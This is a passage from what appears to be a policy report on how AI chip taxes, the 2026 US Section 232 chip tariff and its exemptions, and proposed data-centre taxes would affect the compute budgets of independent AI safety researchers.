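Suppose a safety group has a grant of $500,000 and sets aside half of it for compute. If the price of compute rises by 25 per cent, the $250,000 buys what $200,000 bought before, a loss of 20 per cent. CCIA puts the effect of a 25 per cent tariff on data-centre construction costs at 15.6 per cent. If the price of compute rises by that much instead, the money buys what $216,000 bought before, a loss of 13.5 per cent.

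The table shows how many complete pieces of work the $250,000 would pay for, using the costs above.

| Work | Cost before the rise | Number affordable before | Number affordable after a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one agent on eight benchmarks | $800 | 312 | 250 |
| Renting two H100s for a month | $3,700 | 67 | 54 |
| Testing one agent on PaperBench | $9,500 | 26 | 21 |
| Testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once | $40,000 | 6 | 5 |
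| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | $50,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks, eight times | $320,000 | 0 | 0 |

The loss matters more for some projects than others. A group that can test 250 agents instead of 312 can probably still answer its question, but one that planned to train five models, each on different text, has to drop one of its comparisons. The most reliable agent test was too expensive for this grant even before prices rose.

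If a 25 per cent chip tax raised rents by only 4 to 13 per cent, as estimated earlier, the group would lose $10,000 to $29,000 worth of compute. The chip shortage has been far more damaging. B200 rents more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early December 2026, so a group renting those chips on a fixed budget could afford 69 per cent fewer hours.

If the funder lets the group move money between compute and salaries, the group can keep all its compute after a 25 per cent price rise by spending $312,500 on it. That leaves $187,500 for staff, a quarter less than before. A group that needs staff and compute in fixed proportions would do better to cut both by 11 per cent. If the funder doesn't let the group move money, it can run only 80 per cent of its planned experiments, and some of its staff will have too little to do. Being able to move money therefore nearly halves the loss of research,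 provided that the group hasn't already promised the salaries.

The tax's effect on donated compute depends on whether the donation is fixed in money or in chip-hours. Suppose a developer gives the group credits worth another $250,000. If the credits are for a fixed sum of money, a 25 per cent price rise cuts what they buy by 20 per cent, just as it does for the group's own money. If they are for a fixed number of chip-hours, the group loses compute only on the half that it buys, so its total falls by 10 per cent. A group that depends entirely on donated chip-hours loses nothing unless the donor gives fewer hours. If the developer withdrew its credits, the group in the example would lose half its compute, far more than it would lose to the tax.

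### Whether compute is the main limit

Hiring may be a more pressing problem for many safety researchers than the price of compute. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents were more likely to name talent than compute as the factor limiting which projects they pursued. Cheaper chips won't much help a group that cannot hire the people it needs.

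The supply of junior researchers has grown since then. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Experienced supervisors are harder to find. Compute is a secondary problem to the shortage of staff today, but that may change because more junior researchers will need more compute.

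Grants are getting harder to win, too. The number of new NSF grants fell by about 20 per cent in the 2025 financial year, and the success rate for applications dropped from 26 to 19 per cent, according to Allen and Taufer. A group that fails to win a grant loses money for salaries as well as compute. These figures cover all the sciences the NSF funds, and many safety groups rely on private donors instead, but the figures suggest that ordinary changes in funding can do more harm than a moderate chip tax.

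Outside testers cannot always buy access to a model before its release. Some now get days instead of weeks with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. These testers couldn't run a thorough evaluation even if compute were free. But Axios also lists the rising cost of large tests among the testers' problems, so some face both limits.

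Extra compute also appears to add little to a paper's influence. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the GPU capacity ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher by citations, after adjusting for topic and other differences. If that relationship were causal, a 20 per cent cut would lower a paper's rank by about a third of a percentile point. Citations are a poor measure of safety research, though, since a failed replication may be valuable even if few people cite it. The study also covers only published papers, so it misses experiments that researchers couldn't afford to begin.

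Surveys that ask researchers what limits them have a related weakness, because an academic with four GPUs learns to choose questions that four GPUs can answer and may then report that compute is not a serious obstacle. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper, argues that unequal access shapes which questions researchers ask. Most respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said they would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware.

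Compute is likely to matter more as AI takes over some of research staff's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that results will depend increasingly on how much computation a researcher can pay for, although falling prices should soften this. Jose and Stastny already used Anthropic's Claude models to write their synthetic documents, run test conversations and judge the results. A group that replaces an assistant with AI agents spends less on salaries and more on compute, which makes it more vulnerable to a chip tax.

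### Free credits and access from developers

Developers could compensate outside researchers for much of what they would lose to the tax. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, six of them run by frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer credits to outside researchers. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute could easily afford to raise a $50,000 award to $62,500 to offset a tax.

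Credits are harder to plan around than grants. Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used their access or what they achieved. An award may also be unusable at first. Lavinda, a chemist, received a workspace for 25 people and asked the university whether supervised students could use it. After 18 days the university still had not given a substantive answer.

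In late 2026, two developers also agreed to let outside evaluators work more closely with them. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Evaluators with this kind of access can study systems that no university could build, and a chip tax would hardly affect their work if the developer supplies the compute. But there are few such evaluators, and they work within limits the developers have agreed to. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

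These arrangements make researchers depend on the companies they study. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios gives no example of a developer punishing a tester for a critical report, but a tester who needs access to the next model still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if a tester decided not to do a study. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that reliance on a few providers can make results harder to reproduce.

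A chip tax would make independent safety researchers more dependent on developers' free credits, because credits become more attractive when buying compute costs more. A group might replace the 20 per cent of compute it lost with a developer's credits and run as many experiments as before, but it would be less free to choose its questions and publish unwelcome answers. Credits for open-weight models on a rival's cloud would carry less risk than credits from the company whose model the group is testing.

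### The research most exposed to a tax

A chip tax would most hurt groups that rent chips on fixed grants to train models or to repeat training runs many times. They need thousands of chip-hours, access to a developer's models often cannot replace the training they do, and each lost run weakens their evidence. Groups that run large, repeated tests of agents would be the next most affected. These tests already strain outside researchers' budgets, but the tax would raise their cost later and by less, through the fees developers charge for model access.

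The tax would be much less of a threat to research that uses a few GPUs and open-weight models, especially at universities that already own their chips. The cost of this research would become a serious problem only if researchers had to move to much larger models. The tax would not reduce independent replication at frontier scale, which no outside group can afford now.

The fifth premise is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but a 25 per cent chip tax would probably reduce most renters' compute by less than an eighth. A tax high enough to double the price of compute would be much more harmful. The $250,000 in the example would then pay to train two models instead of five, barely enough to compare one kind of training text with another and not enough to repeat the comparison.

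## Who pays and who is exempt under the US chip tariff of 2026

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 per cent tariff on certain AI chips, with zero rates for research and startups. Critics of a flat chip tax want to protect many of the same users. But the largest data centres also have a zero rate, so the American buyers most likely to owe the tariff are mid-sized companies. Even they can usually avoid it, because it covers few chips.

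President Trump imposed the tariff through Proclamation 11002, published with its annex in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

### Which chips the tariff covers

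The tariff applies to three customs categories of computer processing units and parts. A product in these categories is taxable if it is, or contains, a chip in one of two performance bands. A server containing such a chip is therefore taxable at 25 per cent of the whole server's value.

The proclamation measures speed by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia rates its H200 chip at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores about 15,800. A chip falls in the first band if it scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and exchanges data with its memory at between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second band covers scores between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory speeds between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second. The table applies both tests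 to five well-known chips, using their makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (GB/s) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the two covered chips as examples. The B200 has more than twice the H200's score but is not subject to the tariff. An American company that would owe the tariff on H200s can avoid it by buying a faster chip or a slower one.

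### The zero rates and their definitions

Covered chips enter at a zero rate if they are for one of seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres
- civil industry outside data centres
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. An exemption removes only this tariff, so other duties may still apply.

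The proclamation defines a US data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data generation. An H200 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 of them. A campus cluster with a few hundred chips needs less than one megawatt.

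Research and development has a much looser definition. It includes any systematic study that seeks new knowledge or applies it to a recognised need, as well as the systematic use of knowledge to produce useful devices, services or methods. It does not require a researcher to be an academic or to work for a nonprofit, so a frontier developer that trains a new model appears to qualify just as a university laboratory does.

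For startups, the proclamation uses a term from securities law, "emerging growth company". The U.S. Congress created the category in the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for growing companies to sell shares to the public. The limit on annual revenue was originally $1 billion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must adjust it for inflation every five years. The latest adjustment raised it from $1.07 billion to $1.235 billion, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *EGC revenue cap raised to $1.235 billion*.

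A company does not have to be young to qualify. The SEC's *Emerging Growth Companies* (2024) requires revenue below the limit and no registered sale of common shares on or before 8 December 2011. A family firm founded in 1950 could count as a startup under this definition if it had $1 billion in revenue and had never gone public. So could an AI developer that had raised $10 billion from private investors but had nothing to sell yet. The definition limits revenue but not cash, although cash may matter more to whether a developer can absorb a tax.

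A company loses the status when its revenue reaches the limit, or at the end of the financial year after the fifth anniversary of its first public share sale. According to an SEC release, *Inflation Adjustments and Other Technical Amendments*, a company also loses the status if it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt (debt that lenders cannot exchange for shares) within three years, or if it becomes a "large accelerated filer", a category for established public companies whose shares have a high market value.

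The statute also covers only "issuers", organisations that issue securities or propose to. This includes private companies that sell shares to venture capitalists. A nonprofit safety group usually has no securities to sell, so it would have to rely on the zero rate for research.

### Five buyers

The table shows how the text would probably treat five buyers of H200s.

| Buyer | Best claim to a zero rate | What the claim depends on | Likely tariff |
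|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider with a new 300-megawatt AI site | Data centre | Size of the site | 0% |
| University with its own cluster | Research and development | Use of the chips | 0% |
| Young company with $50 million in revenue | Startup | Revenue of the company | 0% |
| Company with $3 billion in revenue that runs a 40-megawatt site for paying customers | None that clearly applies | – | 25% |
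| Small cloud provider that rents to academics | Startup, or research and development | Its own revenue, or its customers' use | 0% |

A cloud provider's wealth doesn't affect its claim to an exemption for a 300-megawatt site, but its use of the site may. If only 90 of the 300 megawatts serve AI and the rest run video streaming and file storage, the site seems to fall short of the 100-megawatt minimum. The word "new" is also unclear. If a provider adds 80 megawatts to an existing AI site and the total exceeds 100, the proclamation doesn't specify whether the total or only the new load counts.

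The data-centre rate depends on where the chips go, not on who owns them. A university or a mid-sized company could qualify for it by installing its own servers in somebody else's 300-megawatt building. If the tariff covered more chips, smaller users would have a reason to move into the largest operators' sites.

**The university cluster.** In one place the annex limits the research rate to research "involving these chips", a phrase that the proclamation's main tariff clause leaves out. So does U.S. Customs and Border Protection's filing guidance, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*. Read narrowly, the phrase would cover engineers who study the H200 itself but not biologists who use it to train protein models. The broad definition of research makes that reading unlikely, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

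A public university might also claim the public-sector rate, though the proclamation doesn't define the public sector. It is unclear whether a private university with a federal grant could do the same. The proclamation also doesn't specify how much of a cluster's time must be spent on research, and many universities use their clusters for teaching too.

A startup is the simplest case because it can use the chips for anything in the United States. But a startup that rents its compute doesn't import chips, so its cloud provider, or the firm that sold the provider its servers, would have to claim the exemption.

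The owner of the 40-megawatt site qualifies for neither exemption, because the company is too large to count as a startup and its building is too small to count as a data centre. The site could hold about 28,600 H200s, which would cost $857 million at $30,000 each and bear a tariff of about $214 million. The company would pay no tariff if it put the same chips in a 101-megawatt site.

The company's lawyers could try a few arguments. Some of the work might count as research. The zero rate covers "replacements" without defining the term, so the company could say that its H200s replace older chips. Another, odder argument relies on the definition of a data centre. If only a facility above 100 megawatts is a data centre, a 40-megawatt building is not one, and the company might claim the rate for industrial uses outside data centres if its customers use the chips to control factory robots. Customs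 could reject all of these arguments, so the company's safest course would be to buy B200s.

A small cloud provider that qualifies as a startup pays no tariff on chips it rents to an academic. The startup rate covers chips "for use by startups", which leaves open whether a company that rents out a chip is using it. The chips qualify for the zero rate under the startup provision if the provider counts as the user, and as research equipment if the academic does.

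As the provider grows, it can lose its startup exemption before its site is large enough to count as a data centre under the proclamation. At $30,000 a chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 H200s, which need a site of about 47 megawatts. If the provider funds that expansion with bonds and issues more than $1 billion of them within three years, it stops being a startup when its site is less than half the size of a data centre. Until the site passes 100 megawatts, the provider then gets a zero rate only if its customers' work qualifies. Those customers change, and the proclamation doesn't specify what happens if a chip serves a university laboratory in March and a bank's chatbot in October.

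If the tariff covered every AI chip, mid-sized commercial operators would bear most of it. They are also the cloud providers most likely to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the exemptions as written could concentrate the cloud business more than a flat tax would.

### Proving a use

An importer of goods in the three customs categories has to declare one of nine tariff codes. One code carries the 25 per cent rate, one is for products outside the performance bands, and seven are for the exempt uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* points out that neither the proclamation nor the customs guidance explains what evidence an importer needs. It compares the tariff with older rules that let in farm machinery duty-free, which require importers to keep and submit documents showing how the buyer actually used the machine. The proclamation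 allows the Commerce Secretary to require similar certificates for chips.

Some buyers would find it much easier to produce evidence than others. A large cloud provider can cover tens of thousands of chips by showing the power contract for one building. A young company can show its accounts. A university has to describe what its researchers do, and a cloud provider that relies on the research rate has to describe what its customers do, perhaps for years after the chips arrive.

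A dealer that imports servers to keep in stock may have to pay the tariff at the border because it doesn't yet know who will buy them. If a laboratory later buys one of those servers, the price may include a tariff that the laboratory should be exempt from. The proclamation does not provide for a refund in that case.

### Chips on their way to China

White & Case conclude from the tariff's performance bands and list of exempt uses that its purpose is to collect money on H200 and MI325X chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, so it was probably never meant for American buyers.

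On the day before the tariff took effect, the president signed the proclamation and the Commerce Department introduced a new system for licensing exports of these chips to China. One condition is that an independent laboratory tests the chips in the United States. Because they are made abroad, they must be imported for the test, which triggers the tariff. None of the seven zero rates applies, because the chips are not for use in the United States. Importers can often recover a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback. The government therefore keeps 25 per cent of the chips' declared value, the same percentage Trump had earlier said it would take as a fee on such sales.

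A Bloomberg headline from the day of the announcement similarly calls the measure a tariff on some chip sales "as Part of Nvidia Deal" (linked in Clifford, 2026, *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*). The title of Reason's article, cited earlier, calls it an export tax.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected hardly any of this tariff on them. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's performance bands probably explain much of it. B200s fall outside those bands, so no tariff is due on a server full of them, whether it goes to a 300-megawatt site or a 40-megawatt one. Ending the data-centre exemption would therefore raise little money unless the government also widened the bands. CCIA's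 estimate of the cost assumes a tariff on data-centre chips and servers in general.

Almost no American user has faced a higher price, so the tariff is weak evidence about the effects of a general chip tax. It cannot show how much of a tax Nvidia would absorb or whether universities would cut back more than frontier developers. It is also a poor test of whether exemptions invite cheating, since few American buyers would gain from a false claim. The proclamation is more useful as a first attempt to separate deserving users from others. A law that taxed every AI chip would need to settle the questions it leaves open about new load, replacements and rented chips.

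### The second phase

Proclamation 11002 describes a two-phase plan. For the second phase, which would follow trade negotiations, the Commerce Secretary recommended broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset programme that would let companies pay less if they invest in American chip production.

The Commerce Department had until 1 July to update the president on the market for data-centre chips so he could decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web reported in late August that the department had not published its findings and that no details of the offset programme had appeared.

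Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarised a 27 August Politico report on new tariffs that officials were considering. The tariffs could extend to finished products, including data-centre servers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured giving each company a duty-free quota of imported chips, tied to how much it had committed to produce in the United States. Officials also said privately that January's exemptions for data centres, research and startups might not carry over.

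Lutnick confirmed the general approach a few days later, saying that companies that produce in the United States would not pay tariffs and those that do not build there should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that a commitment to American manufacturing would be enough for an exemption.

A quota of this kind would be worth most to companies with capital, because an advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion. Suppose the tariff is 25 per cent and a chip costs $40,000 before tax. A company that imports 150,000 chips with a quota of 100,000 pays $10,000 on each of the last 50,000. That totals $500 million, or 8.3 per cent of the chips' pre-tax cost. A rival with no quota pays $1.5 billion for the same imports. Both companies would pay the full tariff on one more chip, so the quota gives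 the first company no extra reason to buy it, but leaves it with $1 billion more to spend. If the quota covered all 150,000 chips, each would cost the first company 20 per cent less than it cost the rival.

How far this would concentrate compute among AI developers depends on who can hold a quota. If chip sellers such as Nvidia hold them, a university that buys an Nvidia server might benefit as much as Microsoft does, provided Nvidia passes on the saving. Newer chip designers that cannot promise any American production would lose out, leaving every buyer with fewer alternatives to Nvidia. If cloud companies could earn quotas by paying for factories, Google and Amazon could get quotas that a university could not afford. Replacing the January exemptions with such a scheme would remove the protection universities and startups have now.

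### CCIA's request and the November proposals

In October 2026 CCIA asked the government to keep the data-centre exemption in any later chip tariff, extend it to everything that goes into a data centre, and drop the 100-megawatt limit. Dropping the limit would remove the clearest bias in the January text, since a 40-megawatt site would get the same rate as a 300-megawatt one. It would also help large companies, because they run smaller sites too. But without a size limit, the government would have to decide whether a rack of servers in a university basement is a data centre, and the exemption would cover most of the AI chips that Americans buy.

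CCIA also wanted the exemption to apply to separate tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. In November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was harming American commerce. Its draft tariff on Taiwan would be 15 per cent, with an alternative of up to 25 per cent, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). The draft excludes servers, processing units and integrated circuits, regardless of buyer or use. The proposals also exclude chips already subject to Section 232, according to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (안, 2026).

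Under an exemption by product, the university and the 40-megawatt operator don't have to prove anything. This works here only because the government doesn't want this tariff to fall on computing hardware, so it is not a model for a chip tax. Data centres would still pay something under the draft. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers that arrive separately are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft, 羅 reports, whereas a complete server rack with its own power and cooling would enter free.

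At the start of December 2026, the January tariff and its seven zero rates were still in force, and the White House had not proclaimed a second phase. The Section 301 tariffs were still proposals, with written comments due by 5 January 2027 and hearings starting on 25 January.

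## Tax rates that rise with the size of the buyer

Under the January tariff, importers have to declare what their chips are for. A government could avoid requiring this declaration by charging a higher rate to anyone who buys more chips. This would answer the main complaint about a flat tax, but the government would have to know how large each buyer is, and many small users get their compute from very large companies.

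### Brackets and notches

Most income taxes have brackets, so a higher rate applies only to the income above a limit. Suppose a chip tax works the same way and chips cost $40,000 each. Each year, a buyer pays no tax on its first 1,000 chips, 10 per cent on the rest up to 100,000, and 30 per cent on any beyond that.

| Chips bought in a year | Tax on the next chip | Total tax | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
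| 500 | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $36 million | 9% |
| 100,000 | $12,000 | $396 million | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | $12,000 | $11.2 billion | 28% |

The tax on the next chip affects how many chips a company buys, and the total tax affects how much cash it has left. A company that buys a million chips still pays the lower rates on its first 100,000, which saves it $804 million compared with paying 30 per cent on every chip.

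In an earlier example, large users had 90 per cent of compute and an elasticity of 0.5. A flat tax that raised prices by 25 per cent increased their share to 91.0 per cent. If brackets instead raise only the large users' price, by 30 per cent, their share falls from 90 to 88.8 per cent. Small users keep all their compute, whereas the flat tax reduced it by a fifth.

Small users might even gain. If the number of chips is fixed for a few months and sellers have to cut prices to sell them all, the price before tax falls by about 19 per cent in this example, and small users with an elasticity of 1 buy about 23 per cent more. Small users would not gain in a shortage where large buyers were willing to pay far more than Nvidia charged, because the large buyers would pay the tax and buy as many chips as before.

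Brackets make the most difference when the tax is high. In an earlier example, a flat tax that quadrupled prices raised the large users' share to 94.7 per cent. If only the large users had faced that increase, their share would have fallen to 81.8 per cent.

A notch is much harsher than a bracket, because crossing the limit makes all of a buyer's chips taxable. Suppose chips cost $40,000 each, and anyone who buys more than 10,000 a year owes 25 per cent tax on every one. A company that buys exactly 10,000 pays $400 million and no tax, but one more chip would add about $100 million in tax to its $40,000 price. A company with a budget between $400 million and $500 million cannot gain from crossing the limit, because even $500 million buys only 10,000 chips once the tax applies. A company that spends $550 million gets 11,000 chips, so the last 1,000 cost it $150,000 each.

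Most companies near the limit would stop at 10,000 chips. A buyer of a million chips would hardly notice the difference, because a notch would add only $100 million to the roughly $10 billion in tax it would owe under a 25 per cent bracket starting at the same limit. A notch would therefore hold back mid-sized companies that might otherwise grow into rivals of the largest developers. The 100-megawatt rule in the January tariff is a notch that works the other way, because a data centre escapes the tax by growing past the limit.

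Yearly limits can also treat similar buyers differently. A research centre that buys 5,000 chips once every five years owes $16 million under the bracket schedule, while one that buys 1,000 every year owes nothing. Averaging purchases over several years would fix this.

Counting chips also ignores their speed. The government could set the limits in computing capacity instead, but it would have to keep raising them. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more capacity each year, the capacity a laboratory can buy with a fixed annual budget doubles in under three years, which may put it in a higher bracket.

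### The importer, the owner and the user

Customs officers see only the importer, so a tax collected at the border would depend on the importer's size even when it resells the chips. Suppose a dealer imports 200,000 chips in a year and sells 500 each to 400 universities. Every university is below the 1,000-chip limit, but the dealer owes tax at an average rate of 20 per cent and will try to recover it from its customers. Taxing the sale to the university instead of the import would solve this, though the dealer would have to hold untaxed stock and document every sale.

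Renters are harder to protect because their provider's size determines the tax rate. If a university rents 500 chips from a cloud provider that buys a million a year, the provider owes tax at the top rate, $12,000, on each additional chip. Spread over about 28,000 rented hours, as in the earlier example, that adds 43 cents an hour if the provider passes it all on. A flat tax of 25 per cent would add 36 cents. The university would owe nothing if it bought the same 500 chips itself. Universities mostly own their chips, so brackets would do more for them than for startups.

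Renters could look for a smaller provider. One that buys 50,000 chips a year owes $4,000 in tax on its next chip, or 14 cents an hour, so it can undercut the giant by 29 cents an hour. This would make the cloud business less concentrated, but renters would benefit only if small providers had spare chips, because providers that are full can charge the same rent as the giant and keep the difference.

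Frontier developers could use small providers too. A developer that needs a million new chips could buy them itself and owe $11.2 billion in tax, or rent them from 20 providers that each buy 50,000. Together, those providers would owe $3.9 billion.

Splitting a company on paper works just as well. Ten affiliates that each buy 100,000 chips owe about $4 billion in total, and a thousand affiliates that each buy 1,000 owe nothing. With ten affiliates, each affiliate after the first saves the company $804 million a year.

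### Counting affiliates and rented chips

The usual way to stop companies from splitting up on paper to get a lower rate is to count affiliates together. American tax law already treats companies under common ownership as one for many purposes, usually once shared ownership passes 50 or 80 per cent. A chip tax could use the same test, and large companies already keep the necessary records. But Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and neither controls it, so all three would count as separate buyers. A lower ownership threshold would cover more such partnerships, but it would also cover startups that happen to have a large technology company as an investor.

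Counting affiliates does not address renting. To do that, the government would have to tax each final user's total compute, owned and rented. The university with 500 rented chips would then owe nothing, and the developer with a million chips at 20 providers would owe as much as if it had bought them. Customs could not collect this tax, so large users would have to file returns. The law would have to set a common unit for different chips and count hours as well as chips, because twelve chips for a month provide as much compute as one chip for a year.

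The law would also have to define who counts as the user of a chip. If a company rents 100,000 chips and sublets half, only the half it keeps should count towards its total. A startup that pays for access to Anthropic's models has no chips, so Anthropic would be the user, and it might pass on part of its top-rate tax to the startup through higher prices. Developers could avoid the higher rates by renting chips abroad unless the law counted foreign compute, which American officials would struggle to verify.

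Cloud providers would have to report who rents from them, since outsiders know very little about who uses which chips. Providers already have most of the data because they bill customers for usage, but they may not know who owns a customer or whether two customers belong to the same corporate group.

The limit for reporting would have to be far below the limit for paying tax. If providers reported only customers with more than 1,000 chips, a developer could rent 900 from each of 100 providers, or 90,000 in total, without appearing in any report. With a reporting limit of 100 chips, hiding that many would take 900 contracts. But many startups and universities that owed no tax would then end up in a government database of who uses compute.

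### Size in the proposals of 2026

The politicians whose 2026 AI tax proposals took size into account wanted to tax data centres, not chips. *Warren for TIME* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warren, announced an opinion piece in which Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. In a passage that the Miami Herald quotes, she wanted the tax to scale with AI's impact: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay".

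A tax that rises with size could mean a higher rate for larger data centres, or just a larger bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) assumes a charge per kilowatt. If that charge is the same for every site, a site that uses ten times as much electricity pays ten times as much tax, but at the same rate. A flat chip tax also costs more for someone who buys more chips.

Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill with a single tax rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Running an H200 all year at about 1.4 kilowatts would cost about $123 in tax. Four years of that tax would total less than 2 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip.

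An energy tax falls more heavily on users of old chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at up to 1,000, but the B200 produces about four times as many tokens, so the H100 uses nearly three times as much electricity per token. A higher rate for larger sites would not reliably spare small users, because a startup may well rent chips in one of the largest data centres in the country.

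Legislative text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers only data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, enough for about 18,000 H200s. University clusters are well below this threshold. A 20-megawatt site owned by a very large company is also not covered, because the threshold applies to the data centre and not to its owner.

**Wyden's data-centre tax.** Senator Ron Wyden's proposal covers renting and splitting in the most detail. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, an August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts (sales before costs) at a "low single-digit rate". The rate does not rise with size, but size affects who is exempt and how the government measures receipts.

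Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold services to a hyperscaler, one of the companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Small corporate IT departments would also be exempt if the company did not sell AI or cloud services. All but the largest companies would get relief for equipment from before 2024. For example, a data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 per cent less tax.

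The condition on small operators stops hyperscalers from avoiding the tax by renting from many small sites, but it also means that a small contract with a hyperscaler can trigger a large tax bill. Suppose the rate is 3 per cent and an exempt operator with $100 million in sales accepts a $2 million contract from Amazon. If it loses the whole exemption, it owes about $3 million in tax, more than the contract brings in. Small operators would have to turn down such work or charge much more for it.

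A company that trains models in its own data centre may have no sales to tax. The white paper therefore proposes a minimum figure for receipts at the largest companies' sites, based on running costs, part of the cost of buildings and equipment, and a profit margin. If a site has $200 million in outside sales and $900 million in annual costs, and the law adds a margin of 10 per cent, the company would pay tax on $990 million. At a rate of 3 per cent, it would owe about $30 million, instead of $6 million on its outside sales alone.

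The minimum would apply to the sites of any company with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any site that does more than half its work for a customer who spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. The white paper gives both figures as examples. In the white paper, the tests determine only which sites must use the minimum. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* reported instead that only these two types of site would be subject to the tax.

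The $2 billion test applies to the user of a data centre rather than its owner. Anthropic spends far more than that on compute, so it would qualify even though it rents much of its capacity. But it could stay under the half-share limit by taking 45 per cent of each of many sites. The white paper also covers other ways to avoid ownership, such as financing a data centre or guaranteeing its debts, and would apply the minimum where these arrangements amounted to control.

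But the tax would still fall on a university or startup that rents from a hyperscaler. At the December 2026 rent of $8.92 an hour for a B200, a 3 per cent tax adds 27 cents an hour if the provider passes it all on, which is not far below the 36 cents from a flat 25 per cent chip tax.

Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs. That would reduce the advantage profitable companies have over startups that cannot yet use the deduction. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's tax and has suggested adding a tax on energy use, which could vary depending on whether operators lowered households' electricity rates.

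**The criticism from Cato and the Tax Foundation.** In the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) argues that a tax on sales takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. The share is the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so a 3 per cent tax takes 20 per cent of profit at a 15 per cent margin and 30 per cent at a 10 per cent margin. Michel's example is a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in sales and a 15 per cent margin, which would owe an extra $6.6 million. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes would already take 80 per cent of its profit, and Wyden's tax would take the rest.

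Michel adds that if the largest companies are also the most profitable, the tax burdens their smaller rivals more. This is a serious objection to a tax aimed at the largest companies, but larger companies are not always more profitable. Ramzanali contrasts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which earn large profits from AI infrastructure and the products that distribute AI, with OpenAI and xAI, which are unprofitable. The exemption for small operators might also cover the data centre in Michel's example.

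The calculation assumes that operators absorb the whole tax. They might have to during a shortage, when rents are already as high as customers will pay, but a cloud provider that recovers the cost of its chips in nine months has a margin far above 15 per cent. When margins are thin, operators that cannot cover the tax will stop building, and rents will rise until the remaining operators can cover it.

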